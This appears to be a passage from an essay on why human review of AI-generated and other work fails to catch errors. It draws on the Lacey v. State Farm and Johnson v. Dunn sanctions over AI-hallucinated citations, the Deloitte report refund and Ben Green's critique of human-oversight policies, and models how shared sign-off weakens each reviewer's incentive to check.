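A second person can deter fraud without looking closely at every payment, because a thief has to find an accomplice or risk discovery. But that risk doesn't deter someone who doesn't know she is making a mistake. To catch an error, the second person has to examine the work and know something the first person didn't.

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay interest on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and instead sent the lenders nearly $900 million. According to a federal court's findings the following year in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, one person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third approved it. All three believed that changing one field in the software would keep the principal inside the bank, but they needed to change three. The procedure would have made it difficult for one of them to steal the money, but it didn't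 catch the error because all three had the same misunderstanding.

### The lawyer's duty to verify

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever presents a court filing is responsible for checking it. American lawyers don't generally need a second person to check it too. By presenting a filing, a lawyer certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, she believes existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The Supreme Court has called this responsibility "personal, nondelegable", so she can't defend herself by saying she trusted a colleague.

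The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing professional duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and the amount of checking it calls for depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This test resembles the audits described earlier, but the opinion doesn't set a sample size. Under the opinion, managers should also set clear policies and supervise the people who use these tools.

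Some courts have added their own rules. In 2023, the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas amended its local rules to require lawyers to review and verify any computer-generated content. The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, proposed a special certification for AI but decided in 2024 not to adopt it. A special rule changes little for a lawyer who is already responsible for every citation, though it might remind her to check.

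### *Lacey v. State Farm*

In April 2025 two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, filed a ten-page brief for a client suing her insurer. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. The sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025) and the lawyers' sworn statements show how it happened.

A partner at Ellis George, busy preparing for another trial, used three AI tools to prepare an outline and emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. An associate there wrote most of the brief. He looked up the cases he had found himself but not the ones in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed its lawyers had already checked those. A K&L Gates partner read the draft for its general argument and presumed somebody would check the citations before filing. The Ellis George partner, whose firm filed the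 brief, assumed the citations had already been checked.

The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence. When he told the lawyers that he couldn't find two of the cited authorities, they thanked him for catching the mistakes, corrected those two, and sent the brief back the same day with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. They reviewed the whole brief only after he ordered them to explain themselves.

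Even a partial check would probably have exposed the problem much earlier. If nine of 27 citations are wrong, a random sample of five has an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

Wilner found that the lawyers had collectively acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith" because they used AI without disclosing it, failed to check the citations and, perhaps worst in his view, filed a second defective brief. He threw out the briefs, refused the client's requests for evidence, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 towards the insurer's costs. He didn't sanction any individual lawyer, because he found their admissions and apologies sincere and considered the affair a "collective debacle".

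The client had done nothing wrong, but she lost her chance to obtain the evidence, and the money went to the company she was suing. To recover anything for that loss, she would presumably have had to bring a separate claim against her own lawyers.

### *Johnson v. Dunn*

In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, dealt very differently with a similar failure. The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of the state's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. Two of its motions contained five false citations from ChatGPT, and the prisoner's lawyers noticed them. The table shows what each person did, according to the order in *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court, N.D. Alabama, 2025).

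| | Part in the two motions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising partner | Added the citations from ChatGPT without checking them | Sanctioned |
| Lawyer who drafted, signed and filed | Checked the partner's additions only for grammar and typing errors | Sanctioned |
| Head of the practice group | Skimmed one motion and didn't read the other | Sanctioned |
| Associate | Received drafts by email but didn't review them | Released |
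| Fifth lawyer | None (a colleague added her name by mistake) | Released |
| The firm | Had warned its lawyers about AI since 2023 and required full checks | Released |

The drafter said that he didn't normally check citations added by his supervisors. The head of the group said that he hadn't reviewed the second motion in detail because the partner already had. He added that this was the only time in more than ten years of working together that he had known the partner to add a citation without checking it. That record made it reasonable to expect few errors, but it also meant that nobody was checking for them.

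Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that she also ordered them to disclose the sanctions order. She considered each lawyer's conduct separately and did not blame only the partner who had used ChatGPT. The drafter had signed two motions containing fake citations that a spot check would have exposed. The head of the group had allowed his name to appear on both motions but had neither checked them nor asked anyone else to.

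Manasco released the firm because it had tried to prevent such errors and responded thoroughly when they occurred. It hired another law firm, whose 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. Rule 11 normally holds a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, so the result might have been different if it had applied. But the rule excludes motions about the exchange of evidence, and both motions were of that kind, so she had to rely on the court's inherent power to punish bad faith.

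Wilner penalised only the firms in *Lacey*, while Manasco penalised only the individual lawyers in *Johnson*. The lawyers had apologised in both cases, so remorse doesn't explain the difference. Wilner thought that losing the motion and paying costs would deter others, whereas Manasco believed that reprimands and modest fines had already failed to do so.

EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questions whether severe public sanctions are the right response to AI citation errors. Neither judge had data on what deters lawyers, but the penalty in *Lacey* gives some idea of the incentives. If looking up each of the 27 citations takes five minutes and a lawyer's time is worth $500 an hour (both invented figures), a full check costs about $1,125. With a $31,100 penalty at stake, that check was worth the money if the chance of getting caught with false citations was above 3.6%. A fine of that size should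 be enough to motivate a firm that thinks about the risk, though it does less to motivate an associate who doesn't pay it.

### Errors outside private practice

Courts don't usually oversee consultants' work. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid it for a report. The report, which reviewed the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients, cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government had already published it when Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system.

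The department said that the substance of the report hadn't changed. In *Johnson*, Butler Snow made a similar defence, that real cases supported the same legal arguments. Manasco called this "pure luck" and gave the lawyers no credit for it, because leniency would encourage anyone already confident of their conclusion to skip the check. Deloitte answered to its client under a contract, and the public learned about a refund but not who, if anyone, had reviewed the references.

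Government lawyers have made the same mistake. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a former federal prosecutor had used AI to draft a brief, failed to verify it, and knowingly submitted fabricated quotations and misstatements of earlier rulings. It also criticised his lack of candour. But because he had already suffered professional consequences, it only reprimanded him publicly, a lighter penalty than in *Johnson*. Manasco had refused to treat embarrassment in the press as a reason to reduce the penalty for the three lawyers in that case. A reviewer who misses an AI's error can't easily predict the penalty, even within one country's federal courts.

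### Does oversight protect people or the system?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes whether the law should rely on human checks at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The policies depend on overseers catching an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues from the evidence that people mostly can't. If he is right, an oversight rule gives false assurance. An agency can adopt a system that the public would reject without an overseer, because a person is supposed to correct its mistakes. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can then blame the overseer.

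Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. He wants the public to then have a chance to review and reject that justification. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should run without people.

The main reply is that without the overseer, an injured person could have nobody to question. Someone wrongly refused a benefit can't question a statistical model, but she can ask a named official what he looked at and why he agreed with it. It is fair to hold him responsible if he had the time and authority to overrule the model. Expecting to explain himself may also make him more careful, as expecting feedback on their own performance did for people in the social loafing experiments.

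Green's argument is strongest where the reviewer has to make a judgment and can't look up the answer. Bainbridge's "impossible task" fits this description, as does much of the work that governments give to algorithms, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. The argument is weaker for legal citations. The lawyers in *Lacey* could find the errors once they looked, so a rule requiring lawyers to check citations is one they can follow.

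But the reply depends on the reviewer having time and authority. The drafter in *Johnson* had a duty to check his supervisors' citations, but by habit he didn't question them. A software reviewer who approves twice as many changes a month as before may have the authority to reject any of them but no time to read them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that oversight relies on a person with enough literacy, training and authority to notice when something is wrong. Without these, naming a reviewer mostly determines who will be blamed for a missed error.

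The two positions are compatible, because a law could require a named reviewer and also make the organisation prove that such reviewers catch errors. The word "effectively" in Article 14 allows for this. The Commission has to publish guidelines on how to apply the article, and Green's objection will still apply if those guidelines require only a checklist.

### What a second signature does

A second signature can weaken each signer's reason to check, even if both would face the full penalty. Suppose that 5% of drafts contain an error, a 15-minute check finds 60% of errors, and each signer loses 600 minutes if an error escapes. A signer who believes nobody else is checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 600 = 18 minutes by checking, which is more than the check takes. But if she believes the other signer has caught or will catch 60% of the errors, she expects only 2% of drafts to contain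 an error that her colleague misses. Her check then saves an average of 7.2 minutes, so she is better off skipping it.

If both signers reason this way, neither checks. That is roughly what happened in *Lacey*, although the lawyers there seem to have assumed rather than calculated. Sharing the penalty gives each signer even less reason to check. If each loses 300 minutes to an escaped error instead of 600, a check saves only nine minutes even when nobody else checks.

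Higher penalties would help, but in this example each signer would have to lose more than 1,250 minutes before a second check became worthwhile for her. Changing what each person believes about the other is probably easier. If the outline in *Lacey* had come with a note saying "AI used, citations not checked", the associate would have known that checking them was his job.

A record of what each reviewer checked, like the form described earlier, also makes it easier to hold the right person responsible. The motions Johnson's lawyers faced had several names on them, but the names didn't show who had checked the law, and one belonged to someone who had never seen the document. The AI Act is a little more precise for biometric matches, since Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result.

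In the fund's procedure, the analyst could sign that she looked up all ten figures, and the colleague could sign that he read the notes to the accounts and checked three of the figures himself. If the committee later finds an error, it can ask her about a wrong store count or him about a lawsuit missing from the brief. Their manager should also sign a record of how much time he gave them. If he gave the colleague six minutes for a check that takes 15, the committee should question the manager first.
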